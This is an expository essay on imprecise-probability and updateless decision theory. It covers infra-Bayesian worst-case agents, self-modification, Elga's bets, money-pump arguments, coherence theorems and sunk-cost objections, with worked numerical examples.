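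A worst-case agent needs even more assurance, because it can reject delegation if its successor does badly under just one distribution in its set. Suppose the agent can take a sure 0.6 now or let its successor try to work out the combination of a safe, with a payoff of 1 if the safe opens. If the successor succeeds with probability at least 0.9 under every distribution, delegating guarantees an expected value of at least 0.9, so the agent delegates. If the set also contains a distribution under which the successor always fails, delegating guarantees nothing and the agent takes the 0.6. A precise agent that assigned probability 0.05 to the successor always failing, and 0.95 to it succeeding with probability 0.9, would value delegation at 0.855 and choose it.

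A credal set can describe a mind that the agent can't simulate. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy told Filan that agents that modify themselves or build smarter agents run into non-realizability, where the truth lies outside all their hypotheses. With a credal set, the agent can assume, for example, that its successor will open at least nine safes out of ten without assuming anything about how. A tiling theorem for worst-case agents would still have to justify the nine-in-ten figure.

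### When the agent thinks of a new hypothesis

The stability argument compares policies under the hypotheses that the agent has now. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, show what can happen when it later thinks of a new one. In their example, Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. Alice's opponent moves first, but he can predict her policy perfectly and responds optimally to it. If she will dare whatever he does, he swerves and she gets 0, but if she will swerve when he dares, he dares and she gets −1. So Alice commits to daring. Then she sees him dare, which she had thought impossible, and it occurs to her that he may be a crazy driver who always dares. If she keeps her commitment, they will crash and she will get −10.

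If Alice is what Macé and colleagues call closed-minded, she keeps to her policy and crashes. If she is open-minded, she asks what prior she should have held at the start if she had thought of crazy drivers, and follows whichever policy still available to her is best under that prior. With a prior probability p of a crazy driver, always daring is worth −10p and swerving when he dares is worth −1, so she swerves if p is above 1/10. She couldn't have reached this view by conditioning, because her original prior didn't include crazy drivers.

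A normal opponent can exploit this. If he knows that daring will make Alice think of crazy drivers and swerve, he has a reason to dare, and she gets −1 where a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that an updateless agent can't always both follow the policy that is best under its revised prior and avoid this kind of exploitation, and they favor following the best policy.

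Imprecision can make Alice easier to exploit. If her revised set allows any probability of a crazy driver from 0 to 0.2, her lower expectation from daring is −2, so she swerves. A precise Alice who put the probability at 0.05 would keep daring, and a normal opponent who foresaw this would swerve.

Macé and colleagues think an open-minded agent would want to give up its ability to revise its prior only for certain reasons. Revising might take too much computation, or the agent might distrust the beliefs or preferences it could come to hold. Other agents might also treat it differently if its policy were fixed, perhaps because they would find it easier to simulate. Alice's case suggests that even a slight saving may be enough. Before the game, she is certain that her opponent won't dare, so she sees no value in being able to revise her prior and would give up that ability if doing so saved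 her a penny. She would value it only if she suspected that her hypotheses were incomplete. Macé and colleagues acknowledge that they would need a richer framework to represent what an agent believes about its own later beliefs.

An agent can also have too many hypotheses. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) describes an agent whose prior gives some probability to a world run by lizards, who reward agents for refusing counterfactual muggings. Suppose that probability is 1 percent and the reward is $1 million. Before the agent learns which world it is in, refusing has an expected value of $10,000, while paying Omega on Earth has an expected value of 0.99 × $4,950, or about $4,900. The updateless agent therefore refuses to pay Omega even when it is certain that it lives on Earth. Putting the two worlds in a credal set, without weights, doesn't restore its reason to pay. Paying earns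 nothing from the lizards and refusing earns nothing from Omega, so both policies have a worst-case value of $0.

Demski expects an agent with such a broad prior to rewrite itself, since it should be able to see, as we can, that it isn't learning. This seems to contradict the stability argument, because the agent would reject a policy that is best by its own prior. Demski replies that an agent can trust beliefs that it can't yet write down. People often trust a better-informed colleague's opinions over their own without knowing what those opinions are, and an agent may trust its later self in the same way. In principle, the agent could treat its later beliefs as an observation and decide in advance how to respond to each version of them, but it may be unable to represent beliefs as large as its own, or larger.

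LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes the general aim as letting the agent change its probabilities in some ways without fully updating on the evidence. Demski doesn't claim to know exactly which changes to allow. Without knowing that, a designer can't say what an open-minded agent would preserve when it rewrote itself.

### Learning by calculation

A later self may also know more because it has had more time to think. Kosoy proposed a model of this, called Turing reinforcement learning, in which the agent has a computer and can treat the output of any program it runs as an observation. Its beliefs about the outside world may then change even if it has observed nothing new there, which can't happen under ordinary conditioning on outside events.

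Kosoy connects this with radical probabilism, the view that an agent can rationally revise its beliefs without becoming certain of some proposition and conditioning on it. The agent may have good reason to trust its later self's reasoning more than its current reasoning. The revisions still shouldn't be biased in a direction the agent could foresee, because it would already have revised its beliefs in that direction. If the agent explicitly treats the programs' outputs as evidence, the standard update rule applies again.

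A policy can then prescribe a response to each output, so the stability argument can cover calculation too. Suppose the agent may bet on whether the trillionth digit of π is odd or even, and a correct bet pays 1. If its set of distributions allows any probability of odd from 0 to 1, neither bet guarantees a positive payoff. Calculating the digit first guarantees 1, minus the cost of the calculation, because the agent then wins under every distribution in the set. It therefore plans to calculate the digit and let its better-informed later self place the bet.

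Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in reply to Soto's post that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because it can respond to whatever it learns as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agrees, but thinks the earlier self still has the hard task of deciding which of its later actions should depend on which information, and the right answer varies with its prior. In Chicken, an agent that responds to the other driver's move can avoid a crash, but it also gives the other driver a reason to dare. Two updateless agents with different priors might each expect the other to give way, commit to daring, and crash.

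Soto concludes that updateless choice doesn't by itself make advanced AI systems coordinate well, and he suspects that updateless agents would do worse on average in complex environments. His argument is compatible with the stability result, because each driver followed the best policy by its own prior, and before the game neither expected to gain from rewriting its decision procedure.

One commenter suggested that agents should update on calculations but not on observations, so that they would never have a reason to avoid thinking. Soto doubted that anyone could draw a sharp line between the two, or that all other agents would refrain from exploiting what an agent learned by thinking. The commenter accepted that such an agent would lose some value, but thought it could sometimes make up for this with an outside commitment device.

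Early beliefs about mathematics are a particularly weak basis for a permanent policy. Demski and colleagues start from logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes more. The initial probabilities can be almost anything, so the best policy according to them could be nearly arbitrary.

A variation on counterfactual mugging shows how the agent is meant to treat calculations. Omega asks for $10 if a coin lands heads, and may pay $100 if it lands tails. All biases of the coin are equally likely, and the agent sees some demonstration tosses before the final one. If Omega's payment depends only on what the agent would do after those particular tosses, the agent should estimate the bias from them and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. After ten heads in ten tosses, its estimate is 11/12, so it refuses. If the payment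 instead depends on how likely the agent would be to pay across all the demonstrations it might have seen, the agent should treat the final coin as fair and pay even after ten heads.

An updateless agent therefore acts as if it had updated on the demonstration unless its reward depends on what it would have done after a different one. Demski and colleagues want the agent to treat the results of its calculations the same way, so that its crude early opinions don't worsen its decisions for no benefit, but they don't yet know how to do this.

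Omega could also use a digit of π instead of the coin. It would then have to work out what the agent would have done if the digit had been different, although no possible world contains a different digit. *Doubts about Updatelessness* points out that the result may depend on how the agent thinks. If Omega imagines changing the value wherever it recognizes the digit in the agent's reasoning, it will miss any calculation of the digit that the agent performs in a disguised form. It may therefore predict different behavior for two agents that act alike in every real situation. Such a game violates the fairness assumption, and an agent could gain by rewriting how it calculates.

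### What a member-by-member updater would become

Suppose a worst-case agent that updates each member of its set separately foresees its own reversals and discovers that it can rewrite itself. By its present standard, the best successor is the one whose future behavior has the highest lower expectation over the agent's present set. If the assumptions above hold, the agent should build a successor that ranks policies by that set and follows the best one from then on. In the coin example, the agent would compare its possible successors before the toss as follows. Each says "tails" on tails, and each precise successor gives both environments some probability.

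| Successor | Probability of saying "heads" on heads | Guarantee over the present set |
|---|---|---|
| Updates member by member, as now | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Worst-case choice of a whole policy | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Precise, with COPY more probable | 1 | 0.25 |
| Precise, with REVERSE HEADS more probable | 0 | 0.5 |
| Precise, with both equally probable | any | between 0.25 and 0.625 |

A precise successor that thought the two environments equally probable would expect 0.625 whatever it said on heads. It could match the best guarantee only if it happened to choose a probability of 0.25, which its prior gives it no reason to prefer. In general, a precise successor has to follow some policy, and no policy's lower expectation exceeds that of the one the agent could adopt directly.

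This agent can stop breaking its plans by giving up separability and keeping its set. By its own worst-case standard, that is better than becoming precise, which the theorems of Ghirardato and of Epstein and Le Breton might suggest is necessary. This comparison won't persuade anyone who rejects the worst-case rule, since a precise agent would choose its successor by its own prior. Other considerations, such as the risk of sure losses, might still favor precision.

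The agent's new decision procedure depends on when it makes the change. If it can rewrite itself only after seeing heads, it has already stopped counting what it would have earned on tails. The best policy by its updated set is to say "heads" with probability 0.5. It was going to do that anyway, so it has no reason to return to the original plan.

Counterfactual mugging shows the same dependence on timing. Suppose the agent gains the ability to rewrite itself just after Omega's fair coin has landed heads. Its successor won't pay in that game, but it will pay in later games if the coins are fair and Omega makes its predictions after the rewrite. An agent that had been updateless from the start would pay in all of these games, including the first. Two agents that began with the same set but rewrote themselves on different days could therefore keep behaving differently, and neither would see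 any reason to become like the other.

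## Does anything still push the agent toward a single prior?

An agent that chooses whole policies gains nothing, by its own worst-case standard, from replacing its set of priors with a single prior, as long as the assumptions of the stability argument hold. Some critics of imprecision argue instead that an imprecise agent will pass up free money or pay for something it could have had for nothing. Others argue that the agent already behaves as if it had a single prior, so it might as well adopt one. Other pressures, such as limited computing power and the way developers train AI systems, don't depend on the agent's own standard.

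### Two bets that are better together

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues that perfect rationality requires precise probabilities. He imagines an agent whose probability for some proposition H, such as rain tomorrow, spans 0.1 to 0.8. The agent cares only about money. It knows in advance that it will be offered two bets in quick succession and will learn nothing about H in between. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if H is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if H is false.

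A precise agent always accepts at least one of these bets, because it refuses A only if its probability for H is at least 0.6 and refuses B only if that probability is at most 0.4. For the worst-case agent, each bet on its own has a negative lower expectation.

| Policy | Payoff if H is true | Payoff if H is false | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Accept only A | −$10 | $15 | −$5 |
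| Accept only B | $15 | −$10 | −$7.50 |
| Accept both | $5 | $5 | $5 |

If the agent judged each bet by itself, it would refuse both and give up a guaranteed $5. An agent that ranks whole policies accepts both, because each bet covers the other's losses.

In this case the agent doesn't even have to give up separability. Elga originally listed the worst-case rule among those that permit an agent to refuse both bets, but withdrew the claim in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), crediting Teddy Seidenfeld, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich with finding the mistake. A worst-case agent that has accepted A will also accept B, since B raises its guarantee from −$5 to $5. If it has refused A, it will also refuse B and end up with nothing. An agent that foresees this accepts A. Sophisticated choice works here because the agent learns nothing between the bets, so its later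 self has no reason to reverse the plan. Elga notes that the worst-case rule has other drawbacks, such as leading agents to pay to avoid information.

The outcome is different if the second offer is a surprise. An agent that expects only A refuses it. When B then arrives, A is no longer available and B alone still has a lower expectation of −$7.50, so the agent refuses again and misses the sure $5 from accepting both. It hasn't broken a plan, and it never knowingly turned down a sure gain, because it had no reason to expect B when it could have accepted A.

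Still, a precise agent would have accepted at least one bet without looking ahead, and one that gave H a probability of 1/2 would have accepted both. A practical advantage of precision is that the agent can decide about each bet as it comes without ever making choices that leave it with less in every outcome than accepting both would have.

A worst-case agent can get some of the same protection by taking possible future offers into account. Suppose it thinks B will follow with probability s, whether or not H is true. If it accepts A and plans to accept B if it is offered, its lower expectation is −5 + 10s dollars, so it accepts A whenever s is above 1/2. If its set allows a range of values for s, it uses the lowest one, so an agent that has no idea whether a second offer is coming refuses A.

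Elga's case concerns a missed gain, while the traditional complaint against incoherent agents is that they accept a Dutch book, a collection of bets that loses money whatever happens. A worst-case agent that accepts only bets with a positive lower expectation won't accept a Dutch book when all the bets are offered at once, even if it judges each bet separately. The lower expectation of a sum of bets is never below the sum of their lower expectations, so the collection also has a positive lower expectation.

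Over time, however, member-by-member updating can lead to a sure loss. In the earlier example, a ticket pays 1 if a fair coin has landed heads, and the agent then hears whether the coin matches a ball of unknown color. The agent buys the ticket for 0.45 because its lower expectation is 0.5. Either report reduces that expectation to 0, so the agent then sells the ticket for 0.40 and loses 0.05 for certain. An agent that chooses a whole policy buys the ticket, ignores the report and keeps a guaranteed expected profit of 0.05. Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, accordingly treat standard Bayesianism as sufficient but not necessary for avoiding sure losses over a sequence of decisions.

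Elga also considers imprecise agents that make plans. He compares two situations in which Sally, who cares only about money, can accept or refuse B. In one she has already refused A, and in the other nobody offered her A. The possible payoffs from B are the same in both, so he concludes that she can't be rationally required to accept B in one and free to refuse it in the other. This reasoning assumes separability. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that an imprecise agent can choose rationally over time. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also argues that Elga doesn't prove his case.

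A worst-case agent refuses B in both situations, so the comparison with Sally is not a problem for it in any case. It accepts B only if it already holds A, in which case the two bets together determine what it can still win.

Another of Elga's objections seems more awkward for the worst-case rule. He considers an agent that bets according to the midpoint of its range, here 0.45, so it would pay exactly $45 for a ticket worth $100 if H is true. He asks why evidence that can't fix an exact probability should fix an exact price. A worst-case agent has exact prices too, since it would pay at most $10 for the ticket and demand at least $80 to issue one.

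This objection has force against someone who adopts a set because exact numbers seem unwarranted. It has less force against the argument from learning theory, where the set represents a regularity the agent knows and the lower price is the most that regularity can guarantee.

### Money pumps for independence

Worst-case preferences are complete and transitive but violate independence, so arguments for independence bear on them most directly. The economist Peter Hammond argued in the 1980s that an agent must satisfy independence if its behavior in every sequence of decisions depends only on the consequences it can still reach. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson defends the axioms of expected utility theory with money pumps, which are sequences of trades that leave an agent worse off than it could have been, even though it knew in advance which trades it would be offered. He considers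 his arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence compelling, and his argument for continuity nearly so.

Ellsberg's urn shows how a pump for independence works. The worst-case agent prefers a bet on red to a bet on blue, but reverses this preference when each is mixed half and half with a bet on yellow. To turn this into a sequence of decisions, suppose someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the agent receives a ticket that pays 1 if the marble is yellow. If it lands heads, the agent chooses between a ticket on red and a ticket on blue. Before the toss, a seller offers to fix the choice at blue for a fee of 0.1, due however the coin lands.

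As with those mixtures, choosing blue on heads guarantees 1/3 and choosing red only 1/6.

| Type of worst-case agent | What it does | Lower expectation before the toss |
|---|---|---|
| Updates member by member, without foresight | declines the offer, then chooses red on heads | 0.167 |
| Updates member by member, with foresight | pays the fee to fix the choice at blue | 0.233 |
| Chooses a whole policy | declines the offer, then chooses blue on heads | 0.333 |

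The agent with foresight is the one the pump exploits. It pays 0.1 for a choice it could have made for free, so in every outcome it has 0.1 less than if it had declined the offer and chosen blue. Gustafsson, in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, describes the usual strategy for defending independence as finding a sequence of decisions like this one, which forces anyone who violates independence to act against their own preferences. He adds that different versions of independence need different assumptions to support them.

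According to the argument, the agent can't just decline the offer and choose blue, because on heads it will compare the two tickets by themselves and find that red guarantees 1/3 and blue guarantees nothing. This comparison leaves out the yellow ticket that the agent would have received on tails. The argument relies here on separability, which Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability. As *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* quotes it, the principle is that whether an option is rational at some point doesn't depend on parts of the decision tree that the agent can't reach from there.

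An infra-Bayesian agent rejects that premise. When the coin lands heads, the agent adds half of each distribution's probability of yellow to that distribution's constant. The raw value of choosing red is then as low as 1/6, while the raw value of choosing blue is 1/3 under every distribution. The agent therefore chooses blue, and it never needed to pay the fee. *On Money-Pump Arguments* makes the same point about updateless agents and notes that Gustafsson's whole chain of arguments relies on the premise.

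An agent that satisfies separability gives no weight to outcomes that are no longer possible. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* interprets this premise as saying that agents have no memory, which isn't quite right. A Bayesian agent can remember everything it has seen and still satisfy separability, because it uses its memories only to judge what may happen next.

Gustafsson anticipates this escape and argues against resolute choice in a section of his book. He argues that an agent that sticks to a plan it no longer prefers acts against its own preferences at the moment of choice, while an agent that changes its preferences to fit the plan abandons the preferences it was supposed to be defending. Elga similarly compares a rule against breaking plans to one against breaking mirrors, and finds it about as implausible without further explanation.

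These objections seem strong against an agent that wants to choose red but forces itself to choose blue. But the infra-Bayesian agent wants to choose blue when the coin lands heads, and it ranks whole plans the same way as before the toss. It doesn't follow a rule about plans either. Gustafsson could reply that its ranking of the two tickets by themselves has changed, but that matters only if the agent ought to consider them by themselves. The money pump therefore gives the agent no independent reason to adopt a single prior. It does show how an agent loses money if it tries to keep both separability and a credal set that isn't rectangular.

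### Why the case against coherence theorems doesn't rescue the worst-case rule

Writers on AI safety often claim that certain "coherence theorems" imply that an agent that can't be represented as an expected-utility maximizer is liable to follow dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and no worse in any other. These writers conclude that sufficiently advanced AI systems will maximize expected utility.

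In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no such theorems exist. He reviewed the results people usually cite. Savage's theorem and the similar one by von Neumann and Morgenstern derive expected utility from axioms, but neither is about dominated strategies. Dutch book theorems constrain an agent's probabilities but not its preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

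Thornley mainly challenges completeness. Suppose an agent can't rank a Fabergé egg against its long-lost wedding album, and still can't if someone adds a dollar to the egg. It might trade the egg and the dollar for the album, then trade the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar. Thornley points out that the agent can avoid this by never choosing anything it likes strictly less than an option it has already turned down. Under this rule, the agent keeps the album after the first trade. This doesn't violate its preferences, because it never preferred the egg to the album. Thornley argues that an agent that foresees its trades and has transitive strict preferences can always follow this rule without acting against a preference.

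A worst-case agent can't use the same defense, because it ranks every pair of options. If it satisfies separability and the coin in the last example lands heads, it strictly prefers the red ticket to the blue one. To keep to its plan, it would have to act against that preference, and Thornley's rule is attractive because it never requires this. The worst-case agent has to drop separability instead.

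Thornley also accepts that, by the complete class theorem, an agent with complete and transitive preferences is liable to follow dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Worst-case agents have such preferences, so this theorem remains a challenge for them even if his criticism of the other theorems is right.

### The prior that matches the policy

The complete class theorem states that, under certain conditions, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility under some prior that gives every possible state a positive probability. If one policy dominates another, its guarantee is at least as high, so a worst-case agent can choose the dominated policy only when the two guarantees are equal. An agent that turns down a free bet on blue makes this mistake, which it could avoid by breaking ties in favor of the dominating policy.

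Once ties are settled, the worst-case agent's policy would also be optimal for some Bayesian. *What finite additivity can add to decision theory* proves a related result, that every decision problem with a loss function bounded below has a "least favorable" prior under which all worst-case rules are optimal. This seems to suggest that the agent already behaves as if it had a single prior, and that it would lose nothing by replacing its set of priors with the matching one.

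The coin example with COPY and REVERSE HEADS shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose the agent gives COPY a probability w and says "heads" on heads with probability q, while always saying "tails" on tails. Its expected payoff is

w(0.5 + 0.5q) + (1 − w)(0.75 − 0.5q) = 0.75 − 0.25w + (w − 0.5)q.

The best worst-case plan has q = 0.25 and guarantees 0.625. It maximizes expected payoff only if w is exactly 0.5, because at any other value, raising q to 1 or lowering it to 0 would do better. When w is 0.5, expected payoff doesn't depend on q, so the precise successor with even odds had no reason to prefer the best plan to matching the coin.

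An agent that adopted this prior would therefore gain nothing by its old standard, and its guarantee could fall from 0.625 to 0.25. The same problem arises whenever the plan with the best guarantee randomizes, because the matching prior has to make the agent indifferent among the actions that the plan randomizes over.

Kosoy and Appel proved an imprecise counterpart of the theorem. For any undominated deterministic policy, they construct an infradistribution under which that policy is strictly better than every policy with different expected payoffs. The construction scores each policy by its smallest advantage over the chosen policy across all states. The chosen policy scores 0, and every policy with different expected payoffs scores below 0 because it does worse in at least one state. If a policy's being optimal under some prior were a reason to adopt that prior, then its being uniquely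 optimal under some infradistribution would be at least as good a reason to adopt that infradistribution.

The matching prior also changes with the decision problem, even when the evidence stays the same. If COPY gave a reward of 0.5 instead of 1 for saying "heads" on heads, the best plan would be to say "heads" there with probability 1/3, which guarantees about 0.583. The prior that makes this plan optimal gives COPY a probability of 2/3, so the agent's supposed belief has risen from 1/2 even though the new reward provides no information about which environment is real. An agent that kept the old prior would always say "tails" and guarantee only 0.5.

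With Elga's bets, no single prior can account for everything the worst-case agent would do.

| Offer | Worst-case choice | Probabilities of H that make this choice optimal |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | refuse | 0.6 or more |
| B alone | refuse | 0.4 or less |
| A and B, announced together | accept both | from 0.4 to 0.6 |

A Bayesian can imitate any one of these choices, but not all three. The agent's set is enough to predict what it would do in each case, but a prior that matches one case would give the wrong prediction in another.

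A defender of the matching prior might answer that an updateless agent makes only one choice, a policy for its whole life, and that one prior is enough to rationalize it. Vladimir Nesov argues instead that this choice has nothing else to cohere with, because coherence is a relation between decisions in several possible situations and the agent faces only one decision in one situation. To test its coherence, we would have to ask what it would do if someone prohibited most of the policies just before it chose.

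On this view, we learn very little from finding a prior that matches the agent's policy, since every undominated policy matches some prior. Nesov doesn't think this vindicates updateless choice, however. He thinks some kind of coherence is important and that any decision theory needs a place for it. He describes expected utility theory and updatelessness as incomplete in opposite ways, since expected utility theory updates when it shouldn't and updatelessness lacks a concept of coherence.

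### Averaging over the set

An agent can also reach a single prior by averaging the distributions in its set. It may find some of them slightly more plausible than others, and it can use those opinions as weights. Refusing to do this can look like discarding information.

Anthony DiGiovanni answers this argument in *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025), a defense of what he calls indeterminate beliefs. Each distribution in the set represents a way of weighing the evidence. If the evidence doesn't determine which way is best, he argues, it often won't determine the weights for averaging the distributions either. Averaging then hides the fact that the agent had no good reason to settle on one answer. A person forced to name a number may have a favorite, but DiGiovanni thinks they can take that into account without making it their belief.

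Equal weights don't solve the problem, because they depend on how one describes the possibilities. DiGiovanni uses a well-known example in which a factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 unit long. If all lengths are equally likely, the probability that a cube's sides are at most half a unit long is 1/2. If all face areas are equally likely, that probability is 1/4. The description of the factory gives no reason to prefer either calculation.

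He also considers skilled forecasters, whose precise predictions about geopolitics do better than chance. He grants that their record may be a reason to avoid very imprecise beliefs about geopolitics, but denies that it is a reason for complete precision, or that it necessarily carries over to questions about the distant future. A worst-case agent could accept this and use forecasters' good record in a field as evidence to narrow its set.

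DiGiovanni's defense supports holding a set of priors more than it supports the worst-case rule. He starts from maximality, another name for the unanimity rule, which leaves many pairs of options unranked. He imagines someone who can't tell whether working for a pause in AI development would raise or lower the risk of an existential catastrophe. An open letter in favor of a pause then goes from about 34,000 signatures to 40,000. This is some evidence for the pause, but it may be too weak to settle the matter, so the person can remain undecided. A worst-case agent can't remain undecided in this way because it ranks every pair of options.

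DiGiovanni also distinguishes his view from infra-Bayesianism, which recommends sets of distributions for agents that must model environments more complex than themselves. He thinks indeterminate beliefs can be appropriate for other reasons too. He concedes that a set's boundaries are partly arbitrary, but argues that the set is still less arbitrary than a single number. This arbitrariness matters more for a worst-case agent than for one that uses maximality, because a worst-case agent's choices often depend on a single distribution at the edge of the set. Infra-Bayesians take a mixed approach and put weights on whole hypotheses but not on the distributions inside each one.

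### Computing costs, competition and training

An agent might become precise simply because precision takes less computation. The worst-case agent that had to prepare a yes or a no for each of 20 possible observations faced about a million policies. A precise agent can settle each branch separately, which takes 40 evaluations, provided that its answer on one branch doesn't affect its payoff on another. If the worst-case agent can randomize and its set contains only a few distributions, it can use linear programming instead of listing the policies, but it still has to solve for all the branches together.

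When resource use matters enough, the agent may do better with a program that uses fewer resources, such as the one that always says "tails" in the coin example. A Bayesian that thought REVERSE HEADS more probable would behave the same way, so the worst-case agent could adopt that prior as a shortcut. It would do so because the resulting behavior has a good guarantee for the resources it uses, and it might need a different shortcut in another problem. Resource use therefore pushes the agent toward acting as if it had a single prior, but doesn't favor any particular prior as a permanent belief.

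Training could push an AI system toward a single prior, whatever the system's own standard is. Suppose developers train a system on the coin example, using COPY in 70 percent of the episodes and REVERSE HEADS in the rest, and reward it for its average payoff. Matching the coin earns 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.775, while the best worst-case plan earns 0.625. Training would favor matching the coin, which earns only 0.25 if the system is later used in REVERSE HEADS. If the developers instead tested each policy in the environment where it did worst, training would favor the plan that guarantees 0.625. The outcome depends on how the developers score the system and on whether the training episodes resemble the situations where people will use it.

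Competition between agents works in a similar way. If the rewards go to whoever earns most on average in a stable environment, a precise agent with a good prior has an advantage. Peden and colleagues review betting simulations in which a precise player did at least as well as every other player tested. They caution that coherence results show only that an agent will avoid certain combinations of decisions, and don't by themselves show how well it performs. DiGiovanni adds that testing which beliefs earn more on average over a set of problems requires first deciding which problems are representative, and that decision already involves beliefs about the world.

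Whether highly capable AI systems would end up as precise agents is speculative, and people who know infra-Bayesianism well disagree about it. When a reader asked whether a very capable agent could fail to be a coherent Bayesian, David Matolcsi, who has explained and criticized the theory, reported that Kosoy guessed it could. She intends infra-Bayesianism as an example of how an agent could depart from standard probability and decision theory and be better for it. Matolcsi thought it more likely that the first dangerous AI systems would not be very coherent. He also doubted that a sufficiently optimized agent would use worst-case reasoning, partly because the theory's monotonicity principle restricts what an agent can regard as bad.

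Another reader suggested that training would select against infra-Bayesian agents, because their pessimism would reduce their reward whenever the environment wasn't hostile. Matolcsi expected Kosoy to reply that Bayesianism isn't really an available alternative, since it requires hypotheses that describe the world completely and no real agent has any. He was skeptical of this reply because he thought an infra-Bayesian agent's hypotheses would also need to be unfeasibly detailed for it to work well, so an AI system could at best approximate either ideal.

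They also disagree about how useful the approximation would be. Matolcsi doesn't think the infra-Bayesian calculations are very tractable, although he says that Kosoy hopes to find feasible approximations and that researchers have done little work on the question. Kosoy expects that understanding the ideal better will help us learn something about the systems that approximate it. Matolcsi guesses that only the basic Bayesian idea, that an agent revises its beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule describes, will help anyone understand how an AI thinks.

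## Is it reasonable to care about outcomes that can no longer happen?

After a coin lands heads, infra-Bayesian and updateless agents still consider what they would have earned on tails when they choose their answer. Critics argue that this reward shouldn't affect the answer because the agents can no longer earn it.

This objection is harder to answer in the example with COPY and REVERSE HEADS than in counterfactual mugging, where a disposition to pay on heads helps determine what the agent gets on tails. With COPY and REVERSE HEADS, the agent's answer on heads doesn't affect what it gets on tails. After seeing heads, the agent could guarantee itself 0.5 from then on by mixing its answers evenly, but the planned mixture guarantees only 0.25. The agent gives up half of its remaining guarantee because it would have received more on tails under COPY than under REVERSE HEADS.

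The effect grows as the observation becomes rarer. Suppose the agent knows that the coin lands heads with probability 0.1. Always saying "tails" then earns an average of 0.9 in COPY and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 in REVERSE HEADS. REVERSE HEADS is the worse environment whatever the agent says on heads, so the best plan is to always say "tails" on heads. If heads comes up, the agent acts as if it were certain of REVERSE HEADS, although its evidence favors neither environment. Its guarantee from then on is 0, whereas mixing evenly would guarantee 0.5. Before the toss, however, its plan guaranteed an average of 0.55, compared with 0.5 for a plan that mixes evenly on heads.

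### Why should the earlier self decide?

A reader of the 2020 post that introduced infra-Bayesianism asked its developers why an agent's past self should be considered right and its present self wrong. In the reader's example, the past self insists that the answer on heads matters, while the present self has seen heads and is indifferent. Someone who trusts the present self could reverse the argument and conclude that dynamic consistency is the mistake.

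Kosoy replied that one could ask a Bayesian the same question. Priors are subjective, so it isn't obvious why present beliefs should follow from past ones by Bayes' rule, and some people deny that they should. She thought it was still worth asking what an earlier self would want if it could enforce its opinions on its successors. A precise agent would want them to use Bayes' rule, and an infra-Bayesian agent would want them to use the new update.

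Her other reason comes from learning theory. Theorists judge a learning algorithm by its regret, which is how much less reward it gets than the best policy for its environment. They define regret from the standpoint of the prior, so an algorithm designed to keep regret low should stay consistent with that standpoint. She made an exception for cases that call for radical probabilism.

The comparison with Bayesians is only partly right. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, point out that an agent in Savage's theory can make a complete plan and stick to it, or wait, update its beliefs on the facts, and choose by the updated beliefs. Both methods give the same choice. Suppose a precise agent gives COPY a probability of 0.7. Before the toss, planning to say "heads" if the coin lands heads adds 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 to its expected payoff, while planning to say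 "tails" in that case adds 0.15. After heads, the two answers are worth 0.7 and 0.3. So the agent can defend its answer without mentioning its plan or the tails branch.

A worst-case agent has no second defense of this kind, because the outcomes that can still happen give it no reason to say "tails" more often than "heads". We can ask both agents why they should follow a plan they made earlier, but the Bayesian can answer that its plan is also the best one given what can still happen. The Bayesian loses this defense when predictors are involved, as counterfactual mugging showed.

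Kosoy's reasons also support a choice of rule only if the earlier self can enforce its view or someone measures performance from the prior. They don't show that the later self has made an error. But both conditions apply to a designer, who chooses the agent's update rule before the agent has observed anything. A designer who wants the best guarantee at that point has a good reason to build an agent that sticks to its plan.

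### The dispute over sunk costs

Economists had a similar argument a decade earlier. In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein argued that calling the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn rational means also accepting behavior that most economists would call absurd. Under their test of rationality, which they took from Gilboa and Schmeidler, a choice is irrational if the agent would regret it after someone explained the decision without adding new information.

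One of their examples concerns sunk costs. Before the draw from Ellsberg's urn, the agent can pay a fee to raise its payoff on yellow from 0 to 10. It then learns whether the marble is yellow. If it isn't, the agent bets on red or blue to win 10. The table shows what each plan guarantees after the fee.

| Plan | Guarantee if the fee is 3 | Guarantee if the fee is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Don't pay, then bet on red | 3.33 | 3.33 |
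| Don't pay, then bet on blue | 0 | 0 |
| Pay, then bet on red | 0.33 | −0.67 |
| Pay, then bet on blue | 3.67 | 2.67 |

If the fee is 3, a worst-case agent that keeps its plans pays it and later bets on blue. If the fee is 4, the agent doesn't pay and later bets on red. In both cases, it bets knowing only that the marble isn't yellow, and it can win the same 10. According to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, the agent bases its bet on money it has already spent, which economics teachers tell their students never to do.

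The label is misleading, however. Suppose a thief takes 3 from the agent before the draw. Every outcome is then worse by 3, which doesn't change the order of the bets, so the agent still bets on red. Now suppose someone promises the agent 10 if yellow is drawn, for free. The agent then bets on blue, although it has spent nothing. The payoff on yellow changes the agent's bet, and the fee matters only because it buys that payoff. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad* (2009), makes a similar point by setting the fee to zero and looking at the two later decisions separately.

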